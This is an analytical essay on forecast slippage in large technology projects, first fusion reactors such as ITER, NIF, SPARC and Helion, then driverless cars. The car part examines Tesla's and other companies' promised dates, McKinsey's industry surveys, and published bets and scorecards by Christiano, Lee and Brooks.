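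This good start is limited evidence that ITER will meet its later dates. In June 2016 the Council also said that the project had completed all its milestones "on or ahead of schedule", but ITER missed the date the Council set that day. A high performance index is easy to reach when planners have just made the schedule more generous, so it can't show that the later dates are realistic. The modules are better evidence because they are on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay holds up the whole project. But workers still have to join them, install the equipment inside and test the machine. These tasks take up most of the time before 2034, and ITER has not yet shown that it can do them quickly.

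The start date was still in place in November 2026. Alexei Likhachev, who heads Russia's state nuclear corporation Rosatom, said that the reactor complex was 85% complete and that the first experimental results were expected in 2034 (Юрьева, *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%*). The slip rate since 2024 is therefore 0, but it is too early to conclude much from this, because the rate was also officially 0 for the first five years after 2016.

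### The National Ignition Facility's late success

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, achieved ignition about ten years after its target date. Its ignition campaign ended in September 2012 without reaching that goal. That December, the US agency that funds the laboratory told Congress it was too early to say whether NIF could achieve ignition at all, rather than adding a few years to the old date.

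That was a reasonable response to the miss. Suppose a forecaster had given a 70% chance that the machine was capable of ignition and, if it was, a 60% chance that it would succeed by the deadline. After the miss, the forecaster should have raised the chance that it was incapable from 30% to about 52%. The miss would have justified near certainty that it was incapable only if the forecaster had been nearly certain beforehand that a capable machine would succeed on time.

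One commenter on Slashdot's ITER story wrote that the failed campaign had proved "convincingly" that NIF could not reach ignition. Another thought that NIF was quietly approaching ignition and would probably pass breakeven before ITER started. In December 2022 NIF achieved a net energy gain, as Canary Media's *‘It’ll take more’: CFS nets another $1B to chase nuclear fusion dream* recounts, though only if the laser light alone counts as input.

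Both readers could see the same missed date from ten years earlier, but the more hopeful one had also followed recent results, which mattered more by then. NIF had already built its machine and could fire it repeatedly, so every experiment produced evidence about how close it was to its goal. ITER can't produce such evidence until it starts operating, so its forecasters have to rely on deliveries and assembly. NIF shows that a project can miss a date by a decade and still succeed, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because it is only one case and people remember it because it succeeded.

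### Dates from private companies

Private fusion companies don't need a council of governments to approve a new schedule, so they can announce a new date in an interview. This lets them publish a change sooner after they learn of it, but it also makes the old date easier to lose track of. To measure how far a company's dates have moved, a forecaster has to keep a record of them.

In June 2023, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) expected to begin testing SPARC, its demonstration tokamak, by 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest Fusion Energy Reactor Faces More Delays, Higher Costs*. By January 2026, it expected first plasma in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The slip rate, or years of delay per year elapsed, depends on how these dates are read. If "by 2025" meant the end of that year and first plasma comes in early 2027, the date moved one year in about two and a half, a rate of 0.4. If it meant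 the start of 2025 and first plasma comes at the end of 2027, the rate is 1.2. If "testing" meant a step before first plasma, CFS would have expected first plasma somewhat later than the testing date, and the true slip would be smaller.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) announced in *What's new at CFS* that it had started assembling its SPARC fusion machine, with a 75-ton steel disc as the foundation. Fortune reported in January 2026 that the company had just installed the first of 18 large magnets. By mid-2026, chief executive Bob Mumgaard put SPARC at roughly 80% built and expected construction to finish in early to mid-2027, according to Fusion Energy Base.

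That leaves six to eleven months of 2027 to test the systems and produce a first plasma. Mumgaard has also said SPARC should pass Q = 1 that year, which would require another series of experiments. First plasma in 2027 is therefore much more likely than net fusion energy that year, and a forecaster should give them separate probabilities.

The 80% figure also deserves some caution, because it measures only the work that CFS knew it had to do. ITER had completed 75.8% of its work towards first plasma at the end of 2021, but two and a half years later its start was ten years away. Its worst delays came from repairs and safety questions that were not in the plan. SPARC is much smaller, and CFS has not enlarged its first milestone as ITER did, so a delay on that scale is unlikely.

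The date for ARC is harder to test. CFS wants to start operating the 400-megawatt plant near Richmond, Virginia, in the early 2030s, according to Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026). Canary Media reported in the same year that the company aimed to build a grid-connected plant by 2030. If ARC first supplies the grid in 2032, it will have met one of these dates and missed the other by two years. A range such as "early 2030s" also allows a project to slip by two or three years without an announced delay.

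CFS is working on its ARC power plant before SPARC has produced results. It is putting all its latest funding of $1 billion into ARC, which is in the permitting stage, according to Fusion Energy Base. In April CFS became the first fusion company to file for a grid connection, Canary Media reported. Because work on the two machines overlaps, a year's delay to SPARC need not delay ARC by a year. But CFS may have to redesign parts of ARC if SPARC gives unexpected results, so ARC's date still depends on the first experiments.

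In 2021, Helion Energy said that Polaris, its seventh machine, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, in February 2026 Helion became the first private company to demonstrate measurable deuterium-tritium fusion, and it reached a plasma temperature of 150 million °C. This was an advance, but NDTV reported that nobody had generated electricity from fusion by November 2026, so Helion's demonstration was by then almost two years late.

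Helion still aims to supply Microsoft in 2028. It originally allowed four years between first producing net electricity and supplying Microsoft, but at most two now remain. ITER's schedule had the same weakness after 2017, when the start of assembly slipped but the date for first plasma did not. Helion may have started work on the power plant early enough to make up the time, as CFS is trying to do with ARC. Unless Helion can show this, a forecaster should give the 2028 date a lower chance now than in 2021.

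## How companies and expert panels revised their dates for driverless cars

Most of the dates companies set for driverless cars have passed, so they are easier to check than those of private fusion companies. Executives announced them in press releases, at ceremonies and to investors, and almost never gave a probability. Industry surveys provide a second record, in which many people answered similar questions every two years.

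### What six companies promised

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, gave an early date in September 2012, when California's governor visited the company to sign a law allowing tests of driverless cars. Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012) quotes him. Nissan (2013) announced its date in a press release the following August. Rinehart's *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (2024) reports the promises of General Motors and Ford, and Gizmodo quoted Lyft's in 2021.

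| Company | Said in | Promise | Due | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2012 | People could "count on one hand the number of years" before experiencing a self-driving car | 2017 | Driverless service opened to the public in October 2020 |
| Nissan | 2013 | "Ready with multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" | 2020 | New date: a driverless service in Japan from fiscal 2027 |
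| Tesla | 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | 2017 | New dates almost every year |
| Lyft | 2016 | "The majority" of its rides in fully autonomous cars "within five years" | 2021 | Sold its self-driving unit in 2021, then said not before 2032 |
| Ford | 2016 | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 | Left its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| General Motors | 2018 | The same | 2019 | Stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |

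All six dates passed without the promised event, but Google came closest. Its self-driving project, by then renamed Waymo, opened a driverless service eight years after Brin spoke, rather than the five he had predicted. Brin had set an undemanding target, since people can "experience" a car they can't buy. On the same day, he predicted that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade. That forecast came true two years early if a paid taxi ride in Phoenix counts, but it missed if the car has to be for sale.

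Nissan had promised much more, including realistic prices and availability across its whole range within two vehicle generations. In February 2024, according to Nordot, it announced Level 4 services in Japan from fiscal 2027. The date had slipped by about seven years over a period of ten and a half years, a slip rate of about 0.7. That rate understates how far Nissan fell short, because the company had also scaled back its plans. The Asia Business Daily's *Nissan and Mitsubishi to Launch Autonomous Driving Service in 2027 in Japan* describes a plan for dozens of vehicles in at least two cities in the first year, and about 100 vehicles by fiscal 2029.

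For a while, Ford kept its 2021 date but scaled back what it planned to launch. "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," its chief executive, Jim Hackett, said in 2019, according to Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*. Bryan Salesky, who ran Argo AI, the firm developing Ford's system, explained that the 2021 car would work only in a specific area of a city, with a capped top speed, and that nobody would be able to buy one. Anyone who tracked only the year would have recorded a slip rate of zero. By contrast, ITER delayed its start date by nine years in 2024 and made the planned start more ambitious.

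Ford then gave up on Argo in 2022, and its partner, Volkswagen, followed. Rinehart recounts that General Motors lost its permission to operate in California after a car from its Cruise division hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. General Motors later ended the robotaxi programme. Companies that give up stop issuing dates, so averaging slip rates over the companies still naming dates leaves out some of the worst cases and makes the industry look closer to its schedule than it was.

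The table can't show how often car companies miss their dates, because journalists collected many of these promises after they had failed. Gizmodo also found two forecasts that did well. Honda said in 2017 that it would have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020, and the car appeared in March 2021, three months late. Also in 2017, the consultancy McKinsey wrote that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, at first only for particular uses in particular places. Waymo's public service, which opened in 2020, fits that description. Both forecasts were for something much more limited than a car that can drive itself anywhere.

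The six misses are also far from independent. Max Warburton, an analyst at Bernstein Research, wrote in 2019 that people had worn down the heads of car companies by telling them "day in and day out" that they were dinosaurs. If executives gave early dates partly because their rivals had, the six misses should count as perhaps one or two pieces of evidence about how the industry set dates in the 2010s.

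### Tesla's dates since 2014

Tesla has the longest series of revised dates because its chief executive, Elon Musk, has named a new one almost every year. These are some of his dates for a car that needs no attention from anyone inside, or for the ability such a car needs.

| Said in | Event | Due | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Sleeping in the car and waking at the destination | 2023 | about 9 years |
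| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | December 2017 | 2 years |
| May 2017 | Sleeping at the wheel | May 2019 | 2 years |
| February 2019 | A whole journey, from parking lot to destination, without intervention | End of 2019 | 10 months |
| July 2020 | The "basic functionality" of Level 5 | End of 2020 | 5 months |
| January 2021 | Driving more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | 11 months |
| April 2022 | Cameras and software as capable as a human driver | End of 2022 | 8 months |
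| May 2023 | Full autonomy | End of 2023 | 7 months |
| April 2025 | Sleeping in the car, in many US cities | End of 2025 | 8 months |

From December 2015 to April 2025, Musk's forecast date moved eight years in nine years and four months, a slip rate of 0.86. From February 2019 the rate was 0.97, because each new date was the end of the current year. The overall rate is below 1 only because his forecasts shortened from two years ahead to less than one, and they could hardly get much shorter. It therefore isn't evidence that the event is getting closer, as a rate below 1 usually would be.

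Three of the rows describe the same event, sleeping through the journey, but the slip rate depends heavily on the starting year. It is 0.84 starting from 2017 but only 0.2 to 0.3 starting from 2014, because Musk first forecast 2023 and then moved the date about four years earlier. The date he gave in 2014 was less wrong than any other in the table until he forecast 2023 again.

Forecasters need good news to justify an earlier date, and Tesla provided some in October 2015, when it released its driver-assistance system for highways. In 2016 it also published a video in which a car seemed to drive itself, but Rinehart reports that a former Tesla engineer later testified that he had helped stage it. Anyone who moved a forecast earlier because of the video should have moved it back after the testimony.

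Musk sounded confident about many of these dates. He said of the 2019 date, "That is not a question mark." If he had given each of the year-end forecasts for 2019 to 2023 and for 2025 a 70% chance, the chance of missing all six would be 0.3 to the sixth power, or about one in 1,400. The probabilities can be multiplied even though the same obstacle may have caused every miss, because Musk knew of the earlier misses when he made each new forecast and could have lowered his odds. With a 50% chance each time, the probability of six misses would be one in 64. With a 30% chance, it would be about 12%, so six misses would not be very surprising.

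Musk's dates may not have been estimates. In September 2024 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit by investors who said his statements had misled them, though they could try again. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. Musk said the next month, "I tend to be a little optimistic with time frames." A listener who sees the dates as vague optimism has little reason to give weight to a new one, however confident Musk sounds.

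Musk came much closer when he forecast smaller events, so ignoring Tesla altogether would also have been a mistake. In January 2025 he said that Tesla would launch an unsupervised paid service in Austin that June. The service opened on 22 June with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, and cars with nobody supervising from inside followed in January 2026, about seven months late. He had also said, in October 2024, that unsupervised driving would start in Texas and California in 2025. It started weeks late in Texas, and in California every Tesla robotaxi still had a safety driver in November 2026.

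By then Tesla ran unsupervised robotaxis in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, covering a total of about 1,400 square miles. On 21 October, 811 Tesla vehicles were authorised for driverless operation in Texas, including 449 Cybercabs, which are two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. In 2019 Musk had expected more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. He later forecast that they would operate in dozens of major cities by the end of 2026, which will almost certainly prove wrong too. The cars that Tesla sells to the public are still Level 2, so their owners cannot yet sleep through a journey.

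### McKinsey's surveys of 2021, 2023 and 2025

One executive's dates are weak evidence of what the rest of the industry believed. The closest thing to a repeated panel is a series of three surveys in which McKinsey asked industry leaders when they expected various kinds of driverless vehicle to arrive. The first, *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*, covered 75 executives from car, transport and software companies in 2021. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports answers from the summer of 2023, and *Where to next?* reports those of 91 respondents in 2025.

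| Survey | Large-scale robotaxis | Level 4 in private cars | Driverless trucks | Average slip since the last survey | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | 2024 or 2025, on highways | 2026 or later | – | – |
| 2023 | 2030 or 2029 | 2030, in cities | 2028 to 2031 | 2 to 3 years | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2030 | 2032, in cities | 2032 | 1 to 2 years | 0.5 to 1.0 |

Between 2021 and 2023, the industry's forecast dates slipped by at least two years. They slipped more slowly over the next two years, but in 2025 the industry still expected large-scale robotaxis to be five years away, compared with at least five years in 2021. Over the four years, the average slip was three to five years, or about 0.75 to 1.25 years per calendar year.

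Both robotaxi dates in the 2023 row come from McKinsey. In 2023 it wrote that robotaxis would be available on a large scale "by 2030", but two years later it gave its 2023 forecast as 2029. The two may agree, since "by 2030" can mean by the end of 2029. But comparing the two articles directly gives a slip rate of 0, because both say 2030, while McKinsey's own comparison gives 0.5.

McKinsey published averages without the spread of answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the movement was chance. Suppose individual answers had a standard deviation of four years and about 80 people answered each time. The average could then differ by up to 1.2 years between two surveys just because different people took part. On those assumptions, the slip of two to three years was real, but a slip of one year might be chance.

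The mix of respondents could also have changed. In 2021, people from start-ups expected earlier dates than people from established companies. If start-ups said 2024, established companies said 2028 and each supplied half the answers, the average would be 2026. If start-ups then fell to a quarter of the sample, the average would rise to 2027 even if nobody had changed their mind. Departures from the industry could have biased the average toward earlier dates instead. McKinsey noted that some companies had left the market by 2023, and the people who had lost the most hope may have left with them. Surveying the same respondents each time would have solved both problems.

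An average date also does not show doubts about whether something will happen at all. In 2023, 52% of respondents expected the mass market for private cars to move to Level 3 or higher. By 2025 only 39% did, and the largest group, 49%, thought that in 2035 the market would still centre on advanced Level 2 systems. With samples of about 80, a fall of 13 points would occur by chance about one time in ten, so this is moderate evidence that the industry lost confidence in driverless private cars.

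A more serious difficulty is that McKinsey's robotaxi forecasts were for different milestones. In 2021 McKinsey wrote that the first large-scale services would probably appear in big city centres with good weather, and that respondents expected them in 2026 or later, with China and the United States leading. In 2025 it gave 2030 as the date for a large-scale "global rollout". Some of the apparent delay is therefore due to the change from the first big markets to the whole world.

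### Why some cities have robotaxis while the global date recedes

The 2021 answer looks good as a forecast about the first big markets. In October 2026 Waymo said it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and Alphabet's chief executive said it operated in 15 major US cities. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had begun charging for rides in Las Vegas in August. McKinsey put the number of commercial rides in China at more than 250,000 a week. According to Rinehart, an executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu had promised in 2015 that Chinese consumers would have self-driving cars by 2020. In China, as in the United States, the technology first reached the public as a taxi service.

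These services remain concentrated in a few places. California's regulator recorded 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, which is at most about 71% of the company's total. Europe had hosted more than 35 autonomous-vehicle pilots by the time of the third McKinsey survey, but in *Autonomous Vehicles: Timeline and Roadmap Ahead*, the consultancy BCG expects Europe to stay cautious about robotaxis until at least 2030.

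In March 2016, Chris Urmson, who then led the technical side of Google's project, told an audience in Austin that the wait for self-driving cars would depend on where people lived. People were reading that the cars were three years away or thirty, and he said "it's a bit of both", according to The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016). Fox Business' *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW* reports his reasoning that the technology might come first to places with good weather and easy roads. Two of Google's test cities had little rain and no snow, while engineers were still working out how to handle snow on the car's digital maps.

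The first service only has to work in the easiest city, so its success is some evidence of when a global rollout will happen, but less than it seems, because the rollout depends on many harder cities. The executives who answered in 2021 already knew of small robotaxi services in a few markets and expected more, so an opening in another sunny city gave them little reason to bring the global date forward. Argo's closure in 2022 probably surprised them more.

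A change in the expected pace of expansion also moves distant dates more than near ones. Suppose an expert expects one robotaxi city now and a doubling every year. Reaching five cities would take 2.3 years and reaching fifty would take 5.6. If the number turns out to double only every 18 months, the date for five cities moves 1.2 years later and the date for fifty moves 2.8 years later. The expert is therefore right to postpone the global date even though new cities keep opening.

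Waymo went from two cities in 2023 to 15 in October 2026, nearly doubling every year. At that pace, Waymo alone would reach 40 cities in 2028 and 80 in 2029. BCG expects large numbers of robotaxis in only 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035. Even to reach 80 by then, the number of cities would have to double only about every four years.

Some slowdown is likely, because Waymo started in easy places and a trend based on two data points is unreliable. Opening in a city also takes far fewer cars than operating there "in large numbers". But anyone who accepts BCG's range should be able to say which of these reasons explains the difference. If it is mostly snow, for example, several successful winters in cold cities would be a reason to move the forecast earlier.

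The word "global" can also be read in different ways. Respondents to the third McKinsey survey expected robotaxis to be widely deployed and available "across all geographies" within three to seven years, or by 2032 at the latest. Urmson, who had left Google and founded the self-driving company Aurora, told an interviewer in 2019 that it would take 30 to 50 years until robot cars were everywhere, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*. The two forecasts are compatible if "all geographies" meant every major region of the world and Urmson meant every town.

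Urmson's forecasts are much easier to score than most because he gave separate dates for near and distant events. In March 2016, his shortest estimate was three years. That period ended about 19 months before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. In 2019 he expected robot cars in a handful of American cities and towns within five to ten years, and Waymo had exceeded that by 2026, well within his range. Between 2016 and 2019, his latest date moved from 2046 to somewhere between 2049 and 2069, at least three years later, while Waymo was preparing to take the drivers out of its cars in Phoenix.

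## Bets and published predictions on driverless cars

Car companies seldom stated what would count as failure, and they rarely reviewed their forecast dates publicly. A few individuals wrote down the terms of their predictions in advance, some of them betting money, and several later published reviews of their accuracy.

### Christiano's bet on ten cities

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that people would be able to hail a driverless car in 10 US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to thought this was too optimistic, and three people who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He made about a dozen similar bets, and in July 2023 he lost them. Phoenix was the only city with a strong claim to meet the terms, although some people could get rides in other cities through waiting lists.

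An even-odds bet shows only that each side thinks it has a better than 50% chance of winning. Christiano also stated his probability, which was 60% in April 2016, 50% to 60% in mid-2017 and under 50% by 2018. No company could have opened in ten cities by 2017, so the lack of success in the first years gave him almost no evidence, and his lower figures must reflect bad news or second thoughts. A constant hazard would have produced similar figures through the passing of time alone, with 60% falling to 53% by mid-2017 and 47% by mid-2018, but it doesn't suit this event because it assumes that success was as likely in the first years as in later ones.

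In 2023, he thought the evidence he had in 2016 justified a probability of 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast.

The miss alone is evidence for the lower forecast. Someone who said 60% had given a 40% chance to what happened by July 2023, while someone who said 10% had given it 90%. That favours the sceptic by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1. A person who had trusted both equally would now put 69% on the sceptic, a modest change from 50%. The number of bets Christiano lost makes little difference, because they were all about nearly the same event.

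Christiano's claim has looked better since Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, just under ten years after he gave his 60% forecast. If both forecasters had assumed a constant hazard rate, his forecast would have implied about a 3.6% chance of arrival in each year around that date, and the sceptic's about 1.3%. The actual date therefore favours Christiano by 2.9 to 1, even after allowing for the miss in 2023. A forecast of 35%, the middle of the range he gave in hindsight, would have implied about 3.3%, nearly as much as his original forecast.

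These ratios depend on the shape of the curves. A sceptic who expected almost nothing before 2023 and rapid progress right after would have beaten both. Christiano's opponents may have had such a curve in mind, but the bet had only one deadline, so they had no occasion to say so.

### His second forecast

Christiano reviewed the bet in July 2023 and gave a new median forecast of 2.5 years, or January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. Some of his original bets had also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, and his median for that was 3.5 years, or January 2027. He had first written 2 and 2.5 years but raised both within a minute of posting, and he cited this as a sign of how unstable the numbers were.

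Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando that February, which brought the total to ten metropolitan areas. The other six were Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin, according to WNAX's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*. The city of Orlando is too small to rank in the top 50 by population, but San Jose, which the Bay Area service reaches, is large enough to take its place.

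In the four new cities, however, Waymo at first admitted riders by invitation. Waymo says it opened Miami and Orlando to everyone on 15 April, Dallas on 4 August and Houston on 20 August. Its *From the road* (2026) adds San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October.

| Reading of Christiano's terms | His median | When ten cities met them | Years after July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some members of the public can ride | January 2026 | February 2026 | 2.6 |
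| Anyone with the app can ride | January 2026 | Between 20 August and 14 October 2026 | 3.1 to 3.2 |
| The service also covers over half of commutes | January 2027 | Probably not by early November 2026 | – |

The range in the second row depends on whether San Jose and Nashville count as separate cities. Waymo's own summaries are too imprecise to settle such questions. In July 2026 Waymo described a network of "over 10 cities" where anyone could download the app and ride, but rides in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio were still restricted to people on its list.

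Christiano's first median was one month early on the generous reading and about eight months early on the strict one. Either is a good result for a forecast made 30 months ahead, when Waymo served two cities. He also offered to repeat his original bet at even odds with a deadline of July 2028. Anyone who accepted has already lost, more than a year and a half before that deadline.

The commuting condition is harder to check. Christiano proposed multiplying the share of days on which the cars can run by the share of commute endpoints inside the service area. If the cars run on 95% of days, the area would need to contain 53% of the endpoints. But a commuter needs both ends of the trip inside the area. If the two ends were inside independently of each other, the area would need to contain about 73% of homes and 73% of workplaces.

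In September 2026, Waymo's Nashville service covered 50 square miles, about a tenth of the city. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) reports that none of Waymo's services covered a whole city. Lambert reported in October that Waymo had since added nearly 250 square miles in five places within about a week. Homes and jobs cluster in the middle of cities, so a small service area can include a large share of commutes. Several cities may therefore already qualify. Ten qualifying cities by January 2027 would still be surprising, although in the spring of 2026 Christiano expected this to happen slightly before then.

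### A nap from Washington to Philadelphia

Another bet, made in 2010, had more carefully defined terms. In *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), the technology writer Timothy B. Lee staked $500 against the journalist Ryan Avent, who thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Lee bet that on her sixteenth birthday, in 2026, a person without a driving licence would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, nap, and wake up in Philadelphia. The trip had to be legal, and the car had to be generally available to buy or as a taxi. Nobody could help guide it "either in the car or over the air". The two men also named a judge.

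Lee wins the bet for several reasons. Waymo was in 15 US cities in early November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), but Washington and Philadelphia were not among them. Ride AI reported that in July Uber was still lobbying against a Washington bill that would let Waymo operate there without human drivers. Waymo's cars also get remote help, which the bet ruled out.

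Some of Lee's reasoning was right too. He expected the legal problems to follow the technical ones, because politicians would not seriously debate the rules until the cars were about as safe as human drivers. That fits Washington well. But he doubted that consumers would have self-driving cars anywhere before the 2030s, and he thought an authoritarian Asian country such as China or Singapore would probably be first. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Arizona in 2020, so Lee was about ten years too pessimistic about the first city. He wins because the bet named a harder route. If it had named a trip across Phoenix, the outcome would depend on the clause about remote help.

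Lee did not keep to his 2010 forecast. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) recalls that by 2017 he believed large-scale commercial use was about to begin. In May 2018 he was excited by the news that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. Eight years later, the fleet had a little over 3,000 cars. Lee had responded to real progress by moving his predicted date up by more than a decade, which was too much.

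### Brooks's earliest dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is the eighth review. He has never changed the wording of the predictions, only his comments beside them.

Most of Brooks's dates for self-driving cars have the form "no earlier than", as Zimmer's later forecast for Lyft did, so they can't be proved wrong by the cars failing to arrive. For example, Brooks says that flying cars will not be on general sale before 2036 and may not be by 2050 either, which will be correct even if nobody ever sells one.

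He sometimes judges himself more harshly than this. He predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was only 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, even with buyers hurrying to use an expiring tax credit, so his prediction is about to be proved right. Yet he calls himself "way too optimistic" because he is treating 2027 as an estimate of when sales would reach 30%. Anyone scoring his record has to decide whether to treat the date as an estimate or as the earliest possible year.

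A "no earlier than" date is informative when other people expect the event sooner, as they did when Brooks published his forecasts in 2018. He keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none of those has come true.

A forecaster can make a "no earlier than" forecast safer by naming a later year, and the scoring doesn't penalize this. Stating a probability would help. If "no earlier than 2032" meant a 90% chance of no arrival before then, about one in ten such forecasts should fail, and a forecaster with no failures in fifty would have been naming years that were too late.

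### Whether remote helpers disqualify a driverless taxi

Brooks's scores depend mostly on what he means by "driverless". He writes that when he made the predictions, a self-driving car was one that went where it was told with no further human control, and people mostly imagined owning one. Today the term usually means a taxi service that feels like Uber without the driver. Staff in a control centre can advise the car when it gets stuck, and Brooks decided in January 2024 that a service with such helpers is not driverless. He had just learned that workers at General Motors' Cruise intervened a few percent of the time, and he assumed the same of Waymo unless it clearly said otherwise.

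Brooks says the exclusion of remote help was implicit in 2018. Lee's bet supports him, since Lee thought of the same condition in 2010 and considered it obvious. But Lee wrote it down before the outcome was known, while Brooks stated his after services had appeared that seemed to contradict him.

The ruling changes the result for two of these four predictions about robotaxis.

| Event | No earlier than | If remote help disqualifies a service | If remote help is allowed |
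|---|---|---|---|
| A restricted service in one major US city | 2021 | Not yet, so the forecast holds | October 2020 near Phoenix, under three months too soon |
| Services in 10 major cities | 2025 | Not yet, so the forecast holds | February 2026, so the forecast was right |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Not yet, so the forecast holds | 15 cities by November 2026, still open |
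| A taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Not yet, so the forecast holds | 2024 in San Francisco, eight years too soon |

Some entries in the last column are generous to one side or the other. Waymo's 2020 service ran mainly in the suburbs of Phoenix, which may not count as a major city. The 10-city and 50-city predictions also required cars that people drove themselves at other times, and robotaxi companies have not built their services that way.

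The 2032 prediction shows the difference best. Brooks conceded in January 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before his date. If remote help is allowed, the prediction clearly failed, and it is the largest failure in the table. Otherwise it still holds, and can fail only if someone runs such a taxi without helpers before 2032. Brooks could also argue that the service doesn't qualify because Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door. Having to walk to the corner does limit passengers' choice, but few would say it means the service isn't a taxi service.

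Brooks has relaxed his rule for the 50-city prediction. In January 2025 he wrote that even a "watered down version" with remote operators would not reach 50 cities by 2028. A year later he compared Waymo's count with the prediction. Waymo had five cities and had promised five more in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027, which he called unlikely. By November Waymo had 15. It now has to grow by a little more than three times in about 14 months, after tripling in the previous ten. Fifty still looks unlikely, because each tripling takes far more new cities than the last, but Waymo is much closer than he expected. Counting by municipality would bring it closer still, since several of the 100 biggest cities are suburbs of places where Waymo already operates.

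A fair score would use one definition for the whole table. Using the loose definition for this row and the strict one for the 2032 row favours Brooks, whether or not he intended it. He expects to be right about the 50 cities even if remote help is allowed, but allowing it would have made his 2032 prediction wrong.

Brooks's critics think his strict definition is unreasonable. According to *Waymo reveals it has 70 remote workers managing over 3,000 automated vehicles*, it is ridiculous to claim that people are really driving these cars. A remark quoted in a discussion of *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* makes the opposing case that the companies have only moved the person to where passengers can't see them. A reader in that discussion doubted that there was one helper for every car. Critics also object that no distance between requests for help would be long enough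 under Brooks's rule, so he could keep claiming to be right for as long as Waymo has a control centre.

The staffing figure allows a rough check of Brooks's statement that cars are believed to need help every few miles. Suppose that 1,500 of the 3,000 cars are driving at an average of 15 miles an hour, and that each needs help every three miles. That would produce 7,500 requests an hour. If all 70 helpers were on duty, each would have to answer one every 34 seconds. Either requests are much rarer than Brooks believes, or most take only a few seconds. In both cases the helpers are doing very little of the driving. Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that its remote workers, some of them in the Philippines, "provide guidance", according to Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*.

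Waymo's cars can still depend on human guidance during disruptions. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left more than 7,000 traffic lights dark. The cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm, and the requests piled up until waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo paused its service in the area. A human driver would have handled those junctions without help, so Brooks is right that the service falls short of what people expected in 2018.

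A forecast made today could avoid the dispute by setting a numerical threshold, such as fewer than one request for help per 1,000 miles. Brooks seems to be moving toward this approach. In his new predictions for the ten years to 2036, he calls the rate of human intervention the key measure because it will determine whether robotaxis make money.

In the new set of predictions, he also wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox matter to the outcome in the United States. In the same review, he wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a car without a steering wheel. Less than a year later, by October 2026, Texas had authorised 449 of them for driverless operation. This time the forecast can't be defended by how remote help is defined, although the authorised cars may not yet be carrying many passengers.

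### Quiggin's review of a forecast without a date

The economist John Quiggin wrote a couple of hopeful posts about self-driving vehicles but made no bet. In December 2021, he concluded in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* that the posts had been "massively premature".

He gives three reasons. First, he had argued for years that computing was advancing quickly while transport was not. When driverless cars succeeded in desert trials, he overcorrected and decided that progress in computing had finally reached transport, but the engineers had solved only the easiest part of the problem. Second, he wanted the cars to arrive because he was getting older and had never much liked driving. Third, he defends his positions stubbornly, which he considers a virtue in a blogger, up to a point.

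Readers proposed other causes. One thought the forecaster had noticed how good AI was becoming at certain tasks without seeing that researchers had picked the tasks it suited. Another thought he had not listened to people who knew more about the engineering. Christiano talked to such people in 2016 and still bet against them, so hearing from them does not guarantee a better forecast.

Quiggin's account is candid, but his review doesn't specify what he originally expected or by when, so readers can't tell how wrong he was. Someone who had expected robotaxis in one city by 2020 was right by the time Quiggin wrote, since Waymo had been carrying the public in Arizona for over a year, but someone who had expected most cars to drive themselves by 2020 was badly wrong. Readers also can't tell whether he overcorrected a second time in 2021.

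### Two forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from many people and set the terms of each question in advance. They have hosted questions about driverless cars for more than a decade.

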